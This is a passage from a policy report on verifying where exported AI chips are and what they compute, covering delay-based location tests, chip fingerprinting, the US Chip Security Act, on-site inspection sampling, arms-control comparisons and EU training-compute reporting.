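Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that putting a GPS receiver next to each chip would fail because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. A receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so a government would have to trust a device that the suspected smuggler controls.

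Internet addresses have a similar weakness, because an owner can route a machine's traffic through another country. Delay is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light.

### How a delay test works

A delay test has four steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge containing a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity or state.
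3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The signature shows which chip's key produced the reply, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

r = ½ × round-trip time × speed of the signal

The half is there because the signal travels both ways. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 100 km. For a reply that takes 0.79 milliseconds:

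r = ½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km

The chip may be much closer than that, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. A signing time of 5 milliseconds adds 500 km to the radius, unless the server knows that time and subtracts it.

The distance limit calculated from two-thirds of the speed of light holds only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, so a smuggler who built a radio link could have a chip respond from beyond that limit.

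| Round-trip time | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the full speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 ms | 79 km | 118 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

One reply places the chip somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. Replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap. Suppose the replies show that a chip is within 300 km of one landmark server and within 250 km of a second server, 500 km from the first. The circles overlap in a lens 50 km wide and about 230 km long. A third landmark to one side could reduce this area further.

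Export controls often need much less precision. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company replies to a server in Singapore within 19 milliseconds through ordinary fibre, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China. If the landmark were only 100 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within 1 millisecond to show that the chip isn't in China.

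### An experiment on rented chips

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026) used signal delay to check whether five Nvidia GPUs could be where their providers said they were. They rented the GPUs as ordinary customers and did not use Nvidia's keys.

Alpay and Alpay tested a machine that its provider said was in Sofia, Bulgaria. They timed signals from the machine to 48 landmarks, 30 of which answered. At best, the delays placed the machine within a circle of radius 3,168 km, large enough to include most of Europe. They report ruling out 9 of 11 false locations, although their list names only 10, and of those only Reykjavik was consistent with the delays. To exclude Reykjavik, they relied partly on the machine's network, which belongs to a Bulgarian telecoms company. Network ownership is weaker evidence than a delay, because a provider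 can route traffic through a foreign network.

For a B200, one of Nvidia's recent data centre chips, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at known places. This time the devices timed the machine, and 169 of them got a reply. One got its reply in less than a millisecond, much too fast for the distance from its registered location, so they concluded that the location was wrong and discarded the device's result. Timings from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. They repeated the test on a V100, an older chip.

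| | Machine in Sofia | V100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks used | 30 | 167 | 168 |
| Tightest circle | 3,168 km | 298 km | 79 km |
| Reported distance from the claimed site | Not given | Within 270 km | Within 44 km |
| False locations ruled out | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The V100 and B200 tests used almost the same number of landmarks, but the V100's tightest circle was nearly four times as wide because its nearest landmark was farther away. A regulator would therefore gain more from one landmark close to each declared facility than from hundreds spread around the world. It would also have to be sure of each landmark's position. If Alpay and Alpay had kept the device with the wrong address, its circle would have excluded the B200's claimed site.

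For a strict limit, 79 km is a safer figure than 44 km, since Alpay and Alpay don't explain how their calculation gets from one to the other. But 79 km is too coarse to identify a building, since a circle of that size around Memphis would contain both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. A regulator could tie a chip to one campus by putting a landmark on that campus, but a radius of 1 km requires timing to within a hundredth of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to reply.

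The experiment was also easier than real enforcement would be. Nobody tried to cheat. The false locations in the Sofia test were cities such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, whereas a smuggler might move a chip only one country away. Alpay and Alpay had no independent proof of the true locations, only the providers' claims.

### Why a long delay proves nothing

A short delay proves that whatever answered is near the landmark, because an operator can't reduce the time a signal needs to travel. A long delay doesn't prove that it is far away, because the operator or a congested line can add delay. If the Singapore server waits 60 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, possibly in China, or it could be in the next street.

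In the Sofia test, the rented machine measured the delay. That is fine for a customer who runs the software, but a dishonest operator could alter the result and report a delay that was too short, so the clock must be at the landmark.

A server can repeat the test many times and keep the shortest delay, because one quick reply is enough. A regulator might require every chip to give one such reply each week. Deciding what to do about chips that don't give one is harder. A chip that doesn't reply could be in a warehouse, under repair, behind a broken connection or in another country. If 1% of the 81,000 H100s in the earlier 100 MW example were out of service in a given week, the regulator would have about 810 missing replies with innocent explanations. Somebody would have to visit the site or ask for the serial numbers and photographs of those chips.

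### The dependence on protected keys

A quick, correctly signed reply proves that the signing key is nearby, but it proves that the chip is nearby only if the key can't leave the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in China.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that current methods use keys from Nvidia's Confidential Compute, a set of security features that protects customers' data. Nvidia did not design these features to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. This is a serious gap because a smuggler usually has the chip.

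Delay tests are still useful even if keys can be extracted from chips. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys and keep every chip working. That is probably beyond an ordinary reseller, but a government with a large budget might manage it. A treaty between rival powers would therefore need better protection for the keys than a rule aimed at black-market traders would.

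### Identifying chips by their physical traits

In May 2026, Tee and Happel published an alternative that recognises each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their software repeatedly makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

If the fingerprint never changed, a smuggler could record it and replay it. So the software starts from a seed, a number that sets which part of each unit joins the race and how long it waits. The manufacturer would run the software with many seeds before selling the chip and store the results. A landmark server could then send the chip one of those seeds that had not been used before and compare the chip's answer with the stored one.

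Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the software ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They stored the fingerprints from eight of every ten runs and used the other two runs as tests. Matching each test run to the closest stored fingerprint identified the right chip in 98.8% of tests. When the matching could use the better of two test runs, it was right every time.

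These are good results for 24 chips of the same model, but a large facility has thousands of times as many. An error rate of 1.2% would mean about 970 mistakes in each round of checks on 81,000 chips. Even for the paired runs, the 95% confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, which would allow about 1,200 mistakes. Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to tell larger numbers of chips apart. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes of temperature.

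The speed of the calculation is probably a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to make a round trip through fibre to a point 290,000 km away. The server would have to know the chip's calculation time very precisely to subtract it, because an error of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, changes the radius by 2,900 km. A smuggler who overclocked the chip to finish 1% sooner could move it that much farther away without arousing suspicion.

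The fingerprint has to be part of the timed reply. If the timed reply used only the key, and the fingerprint served as a slower identity check, a smuggled chip in China could calculate its fingerprint and send it to a decoy in Malaysia. The decoy could then pass the fingerprint on and answer the timed challenges with a copied key.

Storing the answers is less of a problem. Weekly checks for five years need about 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend about an hour and 40 minutes on each chip before selling it, or nearly 12 hours if the checks were daily.

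Alpay and Alpay also fingerprinted their rented chips by measuring how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy work. Their software told two chips apart without a mistake, but those were different models, so the result is little evidence that it could tell one B200 from another. They argue that the fingerprint stops a decoy from answering for the real chip, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because the RIPE Atlas devices timed the machine's network connection and not a reply from the GPU. Their certificate can reveal whether someone altered the measurements afterwards, but not whether the chip and the network connection were in the same place.

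The memory test is more convincing as a way to identify the chip's model. The V100's memory behaves as a single block. The H200's processing units fall into two groups of 66, and the B200's into two groups of 74, each of which takes about 15 billionths of a second longer to reach the other half's memory than its own. A customer who pays for a B200 and gets an H200 could notice the difference. Identifying the model would also help someone estimate a site's training capacity.

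### From a proposal to a bill

Cryptographers have studied timed challenges since 1993. Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in *Location verification for AI chips*, an April 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. According to *Transformer*, developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers can use it to track the performance of their chips across data centres, and it could also indicate which country each chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. An honest company might install the software to find a stolen server, but its use for enforcement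 is limited because it is optional and smugglers have good reason not to install it.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. It does not necessarily require a delay test. A July 2025 draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
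- periodic certifications by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls all the chips
- "ping-based" location checks, meaning delay tests that use a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce thinks can verify a chip's location with significant confidence

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the committee's text, notes that the bill would require only one kind of mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department. The department could therefore choose certifications, which rely on the certifying company's word. The post also compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. Rehman has no legal training and supports a stricter law.

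| Duty | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering takes shape | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

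If the president signed a law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. The department could act before either deadline.

The March text would deal with missing replies by requiring exporters to tell the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. It would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because inspectors could later use it to check compliance with a treaty. That seems right, since a location test is much more useful to someone who already knows where each chip belongs.

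The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) confirms that the Act is one of three export control bills in the House's final version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signed off on all three the week before. As of 9 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill. Such bills nearly always pass, but lobbying can still change their contents, as in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, had another chip export measure removed.

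Even if the Act passes, it will cover only part of the world's AI chips. The March version applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the US, such as those at Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene. Chips already abroad would probably come under it only when their owners moved or resold them. It would cover Huawei's chips, such as those at Horinger, only if American export law applied to them.

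### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and he supports the bill, so it is not strong evidence by itself.

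The 2026 experiments are better evidence, and they support Foster on the basic technology. Large numbers of chips shouldn't overload the landmark servers either, since a million chips each answering once an hour would send only about 280 replies a second. The industry's claim that the method is untested is stronger, because Alpay and Alpay rented five chips and Tee and Happel rented 24, all from hosts that had no reason to interfere. A trial with several thousand chips, in which a separate team tried to hide some of them, would be a much better test. The Commerce Department could run one before the first deadline.

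Some critics worry that location software would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project that would have let officials decrypt phone calls. The comparison is loose, because signing a random number gives nobody access to the chip's data. Still, any software that answers outside messages gives hackers something new to attack. Operators that keep their AI chips off the public internet would also need to pass the challenges through a gateway, which adds delay and so widens the circle in which the chip could be.

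*The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The clause prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand such a mechanism, but it doesn't forbid a company to build one. The July 2025 draft also rules out any requirement that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity or make manufacturers build location checks into the hardware. Location checks in software are quicker to introduce and easier to correct, but they are also easier for an owner to tamper with.

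Location tests could also hurt sales, since foreign buyers may not want American officials to know where their chips are. Beijing criticised the export measures in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Some buyers could turn to Huawei, though they would get much less computing from each megawatt, as at Horinger.

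Supporters expect the checks to increase some sales. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*) that the US could ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries if it could make sure they stayed there. The July 2025 draft has the same aim and would let the department speed up licences for chips with stronger mechanisms. This is plausible, but buyers will gain nothing by accepting the checks if the government still takes as long to issue licences.

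The privacy risk depends mostly on what the landmark servers store. A single reply reveals the chip's identity, its approximate location and the time. Years of replies would show where a company keeps its chips, when it moves them and possibly when it switches them off, which would help a rival or someone planning an attack on a data centre. But an export regulator usually needs to know only whether a chip is in a permitted country. The servers could store "yes" or "not confirmed" and delete the exact times after a few weeks, unless the regulator had opened an investigation. The July 2025 draft requires the department to prioritise reducing confidentiality risks only when it introduces the stronger mechanisms, but that duty should apply from the beginning.

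### What a location test leaves out

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still be used by someone whom export controls are meant to exclude. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia and send its programs over the internet. The chips would pass every delay test because they had never moved. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill in Congress would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. To enforce that requirement, the department would need to know who the customers are, and only the cloud company has that information.

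Several customers can also share one site, as SpaceX and Anthropic do in Memphis. A chip's location doesn't show which of them is using it, or whether it is working alone or with 50,000 others on the same training run. Its reply to a landmark server would look the same whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. Proving what a chip has computed takes different evidence. Congress at one point considered having the Commerce Department study "workload verification methods", among others, but the July 2025 draft appears to delete them from the list.

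## Inspections, inventories and export records

A delay test works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network. It can't detect the diversion of a chip that is still on a ship, in a customs shed or in a reseller's warehouse. To account for chips at every stage, an authority needs export records, an inventory of each site, and a way to verify that inventory, most directly by sending an inspector.

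### From shipping papers to the rack

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how such an inspection could work under US export law. The inspector would come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, or from a private auditor that BIS had accredited, although no accreditation system exists yet. Most of the work comes before the visit:

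1. The inspector compares the export licence with the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement of who will use the chips and for what. Names, quantities and destinations should match.
2. The inspector follows the shipment through the air waybill or bill of lading (the carrier's record of what it took on board and for whom), the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log.
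3. The company sends a list of serial numbers, a plan showing what is in each rack, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspector.
4. On site, the inspector picks a random sample of chips and compares their serial numbers with the list.
5. The inspector checks that the equipment works, takes photographs tagged with the time and place, and reports any discrepancy.

The number of chips to expect comes from a simple account:

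chips expected = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent away

If a site had 10,000 chips in January, received 2,000 and sent back 50 that had failed, it should have 11,950. US records often don't allow this calculation. Export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many are at a site now, and the general record-keeping rules don't require an inventory log.

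Documents are easy to forge and get harder to follow with each resale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders and a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every sale would be impractical. They would use documents mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited buyers.

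Even rough records can expose a large fraud. If export filings show that a company bought 20,000 H100s, its site should have a power supply of at least 25 MW. An inspector who finds a building with a 5 MW connection can tell without checking serial numbers that most of the chips are somewhere else.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 1% of them, or 100, are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all present is about 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

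n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299

The exact sample size is 294 chips, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. The number depends heavily on how small a loss the inspector wants to detect.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The size of the site hardly affects how many chips inspectors need to sample. Detecting a 1% loss among the 81,000 H100s in the earlier 100 MW example takes a sample of 298.

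Inspectors have to sample chips from across the whole building. At 72 chips per rack, 10,000 chips fill 139 racks. If a smuggler has replaced two of those racks with fakes, an inspector who checks all 360 chips in five randomly chosen racks has only a 7% chance of choosing a fake rack.

A hundred chips are too few to train an advanced model. But a government that took 1% of the chips from each of 100 sites with 81,000 H100s would have enough to fill another 100 MW site. Inspectors would probably detect this. If they checked 298 chips at each of only three sites, the chance of finding nothing wrong would be about 1 in 8,000.

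All these figures assume that the inspector recognises every fake in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the sample has to double to about 600. If the inspector only compares labels with a list, a replica with the right label will pass every time, so no sample is large enough to detect it.

### Replicas and how to catch them

*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice's announcement of the 2026 Super Micro indictment, describes an alleged attempt to deceive inspectors with thousands of non-working replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. The charges are allegations, but they show why inspectors have to check more than the labels on servers.

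Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the company's representatives are the people it named in advance, examine labels for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. The best test is to switch on a sampled chip and request a signed reply, as in a delay test, because a replica has no key to sign with. This takes longer than reading a label, so they suggest checking serial numbers first and then using signatures to confirm the results.

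Servers in storage are harder to inspect because they have no power. The inspector could choose a few boxes at random and watch staff connect the servers at a test bench. A buyer that leaves new AI chips in a warehouse for months should arouse suspicion anyway, since the chips lose value quickly. The authority should be careful about relying on audits by the seller, whose staff may profit from the sale.

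### Alternatives to a visit

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how reliably it would detect a violation and how much access it needs. They based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. A "high" reliability rating means even a well-funded buyer with links to a government would find the method difficult to evade, and "low" means a buyer with moderate resources could defeat it alone.

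| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Review time, though software could do much of it |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Travel and many hours of staff time |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up | Secure cameras at every site |
| Guided video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time on both sides |
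| Short-notice return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |

Fixed cameras could watch the racks between inspections. Each would have a digital certificate to prove which device the footage came from, and would be in view of another camera so that nobody could tamper with it unseen. The main danger is that the company could replace the live footage with AI-generated video. Nuclear inspectors have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so the company would have to deceive both at once.

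In a guided walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code that the auditor has just made up. Unpredictable requests make a prepared video useless. They offer less protection against software that alters live video, which the inspected company could use because it holds the camera. A walkthrough would be much stronger if the chips on screen also had to sign random numbers.

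With a return request, BIS would name a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it by courier to a US embassy or consulate. Staff there would examine the chip and send it back. BIS would first need a central register of who owns which chip. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because they already replace broken chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 GPUs, the yearly replacement rate was about 0.45%.

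That may underestimate the work for newer hardware. Nvidia's GB200 puts two GPUs and a conventional processor on one board, so an owner can't send back just one GPU. The "high" rating also seems too favorable, because 48 hours is long enough to fly a chip from southern China to Singapore. This would be easy for one chip, but repeating it for dozens would be expensive and hard to hide.

Return requests would work best against companies that resell nearly everything they buy. If a buyer has diverted 90% of its chips, two random requests have a 99% chance of selecting at least one diverted chip. If it has diverted 1%, the authority would need about 300 requests, and a visit would be simpler.

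BIS can't visit every site. Avellar and Grunewald say its budget is small and its technology outdated, and doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They therefore suggest continuous delay tests, occasional video checks, and visits for risky exports or when something looks wrong.

### Approved data centres abroad

The US has already written rules that require many of these records. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme for foreign data centres. Once BIS has approved a site, exporters can send it chips without applying for a licence for each shipment.

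The June 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to disclose the address of every site, any links to foreign armed forces, their security arrangements and a plan showing how much computing power each use needs. They must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Applicants for a "national" approval must list current and potential customers and explain how they can verify that the chips have stayed in the country, for example with delay tests.

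Approved sites must report their current inventory to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every six months, including when each item arrived and who received it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Under BIS rules, they can move chips within the country only to another approved site of the same company. BIS also publishes each approved site's name and location and may ask the host government for assurances, according to its announcement of the scheme.

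With six months between inventories, a company could receive chips in January, sell them in February and not have to account for them until the summer. Under nuclear safeguards, governments normally report changes in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. Chip owners could easily meet a similar deadline because they would only have to report deliveries and removals.

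The scheme's current legal status is uncertain. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of AI chips, split the scheme into "universal" and "national" approvals. *New BIS License Types C76* describes the application process for national approvals as intensive. The government announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, and formally did so on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect.

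The two kinds of approval therefore probably no longer exist. The original 2024 scheme is older than the Diffusion Rule and could survive without it, but the November rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the scheme, and its summary doesn't mention approved data centres. Law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says that the November rule removes "most of" the Diffusion Rule, so some of the 2025 wording may remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security has withdrawn such privileges before, when it ended a related scheme for foreign-owned chip factories in China in August 2025.

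The November rule makes good records more important, whatever happens to the scheme. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that rents out a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centre requirement covers some of the remote access that Congress wants to control through legislation.

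Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which together need less than 1 MW.

### What chip inspectors can learn from arms control

Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties start with a declaration. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of their nuclear material, which its inspectors then check. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their weapons and certain chemical plants within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for them. Of these treaties, New START, a US–Russian agreement that expired in February 2026, had the system most similar to a chip inventory.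 Every missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered had a unique number that inspectors could compare with a database.

A declaration is useful only if inspectors can also check sites it doesn't list. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. The agency later began to assess each country as a whole, using many sources of information. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips, arguing that inspections have to be part of a wider system.

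Under an agreement that most countries have accepted, the IAEA can visit additional places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if its inspectors are already at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention formally goes further by letting any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, which the inspected country has no right to refuse. That country may get only 12 hours' notice, but it can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a false accusation would be embarrassing and might invite one in return.

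Short notice is more important when inspectors are checking computations than when they are counting chips. Removing 10,000 installed chips in four and a half days would take many workers and lorries, which inspectors at the gate would see. Operators can stop a forbidden training run in seconds, and may need only minutes to delete its files.

Both treaties also let the host protect its secrets, an arrangement called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a random sample of rooms, which they choose. An AI company could hide its network layout and keep inspectors away from its models. But if it logged off the computers, inspectors couldn't test whether the chips worked. A better compromise would be to run a small test program that showed only each chip's identity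 and whether it had signed correctly. Both sides would examine the program beforehand.

### Comparing chips with plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. Each chip is a separate object with its own serial number and cryptographic keys, so an honest count has no margin of error. Plutonium at a processing plant is often in solution or powder, and every measurement of it has some error. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, and the IAEA considers 8 kg enough for a bomb.

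Chips are much bulkier than plutonium in dangerous quantities. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about half a litre, whereas a developer would need about 8,000 H100s and 10 MW of power to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. Chips also become outdated, so a stolen batch matters less after five years, while plutonium stays usable for much longer than any treaty is likely to last.

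In other ways, chips are harder to control than fissile material. Fissile material gives off radiation that a detector can pick up at close range, but a switched-off chip gives no sign of its presence. Governments or a few licensed companies hold most fissile material, whereas thousands of private businesses own AI chips and trade them legally. Nuclear inspectors can also check how enriched uranium is, because weapons usually need much higher enrichment than ordinary reactor fuel, but an AI chip can be used for a forbidden purpose without being modified.

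Broken chips create a further gap, because an owner could report stolen chips as failures. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 81,000 chips would discard about 365 annually. Inspectors could close the gap by requiring owners to keep failed chips until the next visit, or to return them to the manufacturer and show the receipt. They would also have reason to investigate a site that reported several times the usual failure rate.

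### The right to enter

Environmental inspectors have much stronger legal powers than anyone checking exported chips. Under the US Clean Air Act, officials can enter a regulated site, inspect its records and sample its emissions, and they can seek a court warrant if the owner refuses. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires visits at least once a year to the highest-risk sites and once every three years to the lowest-risk. It covers combustion plants with a thermal input of 50 MW or more, which could include a large compute facility's backup generators.

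US officials have no such power in Malaysia or Singapore. They need the host government's cooperation as well as the owner's consent, which is why the scheme for approved data centres asks for consent in advance. BIS can threaten to stop future exports if an owner refuses, but the threat has little effect on a company that already has all the chips it wants. Under a treaty, each member would have to give inspectors a right of entry in its own law, because otherwise a private company could turn them away.

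The problem is much smaller within one country. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same powers as an environmental regulator, and the two could visit a facility together to save time. Each would still need its own authority, because the right to read a diesel generator's hour meter doesn't include the right to open the server racks.

Regulators should also publish the results of their inspections. The EU directive requires the authority to publish a report within four months of a visit. An AI regulator could disclose the date of its visit, the number of chips it checked and whether they matched the inventory, but not serial numbers or a rack plan.

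## Records of the training run: showing what the chips were used for

A chip inventory shows only what a site could compute. To find out what it did compute, a regulator needs records from the company that ran the jobs and a way to test whether the records are true.

### What developers have to declare

Under EU law, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100 MW site from the earlier examples would pass that threshold in less than four days. The duty covers any model that reaches the EU market, wherever the developer trained it.

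An annex to the EU AI Act also requires developers to document the computing resources and time they used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A voluntary code of practice provides a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Developers use it to give the Commission's AI Office the total FLOP to two significant figures, the training time in calendar days, the total days of use across all chips of each type, and the energy in megawatt-hours. National authorities get the same energy figure, but only the order of magnitude of the FLOP and a range for the training time, such as one to three months. Both receive the information only on request and must keep it confidential.

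The form has no field for the place of training, so a developer can complete it without naming a single data centre.

The AI Office could still use the form for a basic consistency check. The 36-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 81,000 H100s would appear as 2.9 million H100 days and about 86,000 megawatt-hours. These figures imply 1.2 kilowatts per chip and 40% utilisation, both plausible. If the developer entered 10^25 FLOP for the same number of chip days, utilisation would be only 4%, and the AI Office should ask the developer to explain the low figure.

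But all the figures come from the developer, and a developer that doesn't know the energy use may estimate it from the computing resources. If that estimate is based on the FLOP figure, it can't be used to check the FLOP figure. The form also accepts "N/A" if the data centre operator hasn't supplied the necessary information.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. For the most common type of model, the architecture method counts about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^26 FLOP. If a developer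 submitted both estimates, a large gap between them would reveal a mistake or a false entry.

The US government briefly asked for the locations of large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*, it also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Federal Register text (2023) describes a cluster as machines in a single data centre with fast connections and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. By that definition, the 100 MW site would be just too small at 16 bits, with 8.0 × 10^19, but large enough at 8 bits. A company with two separate sites just under the limit would have had no cluster to report.

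BIS, the US export control agency, surveyed known developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required quarterly reports on that quarter's activities and plans for the next six months. BIS would have kept the reports confidential. The proposal was still not final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty behind the proposal.

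California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They mainly require safety plans and incident reports, not details of a training run.

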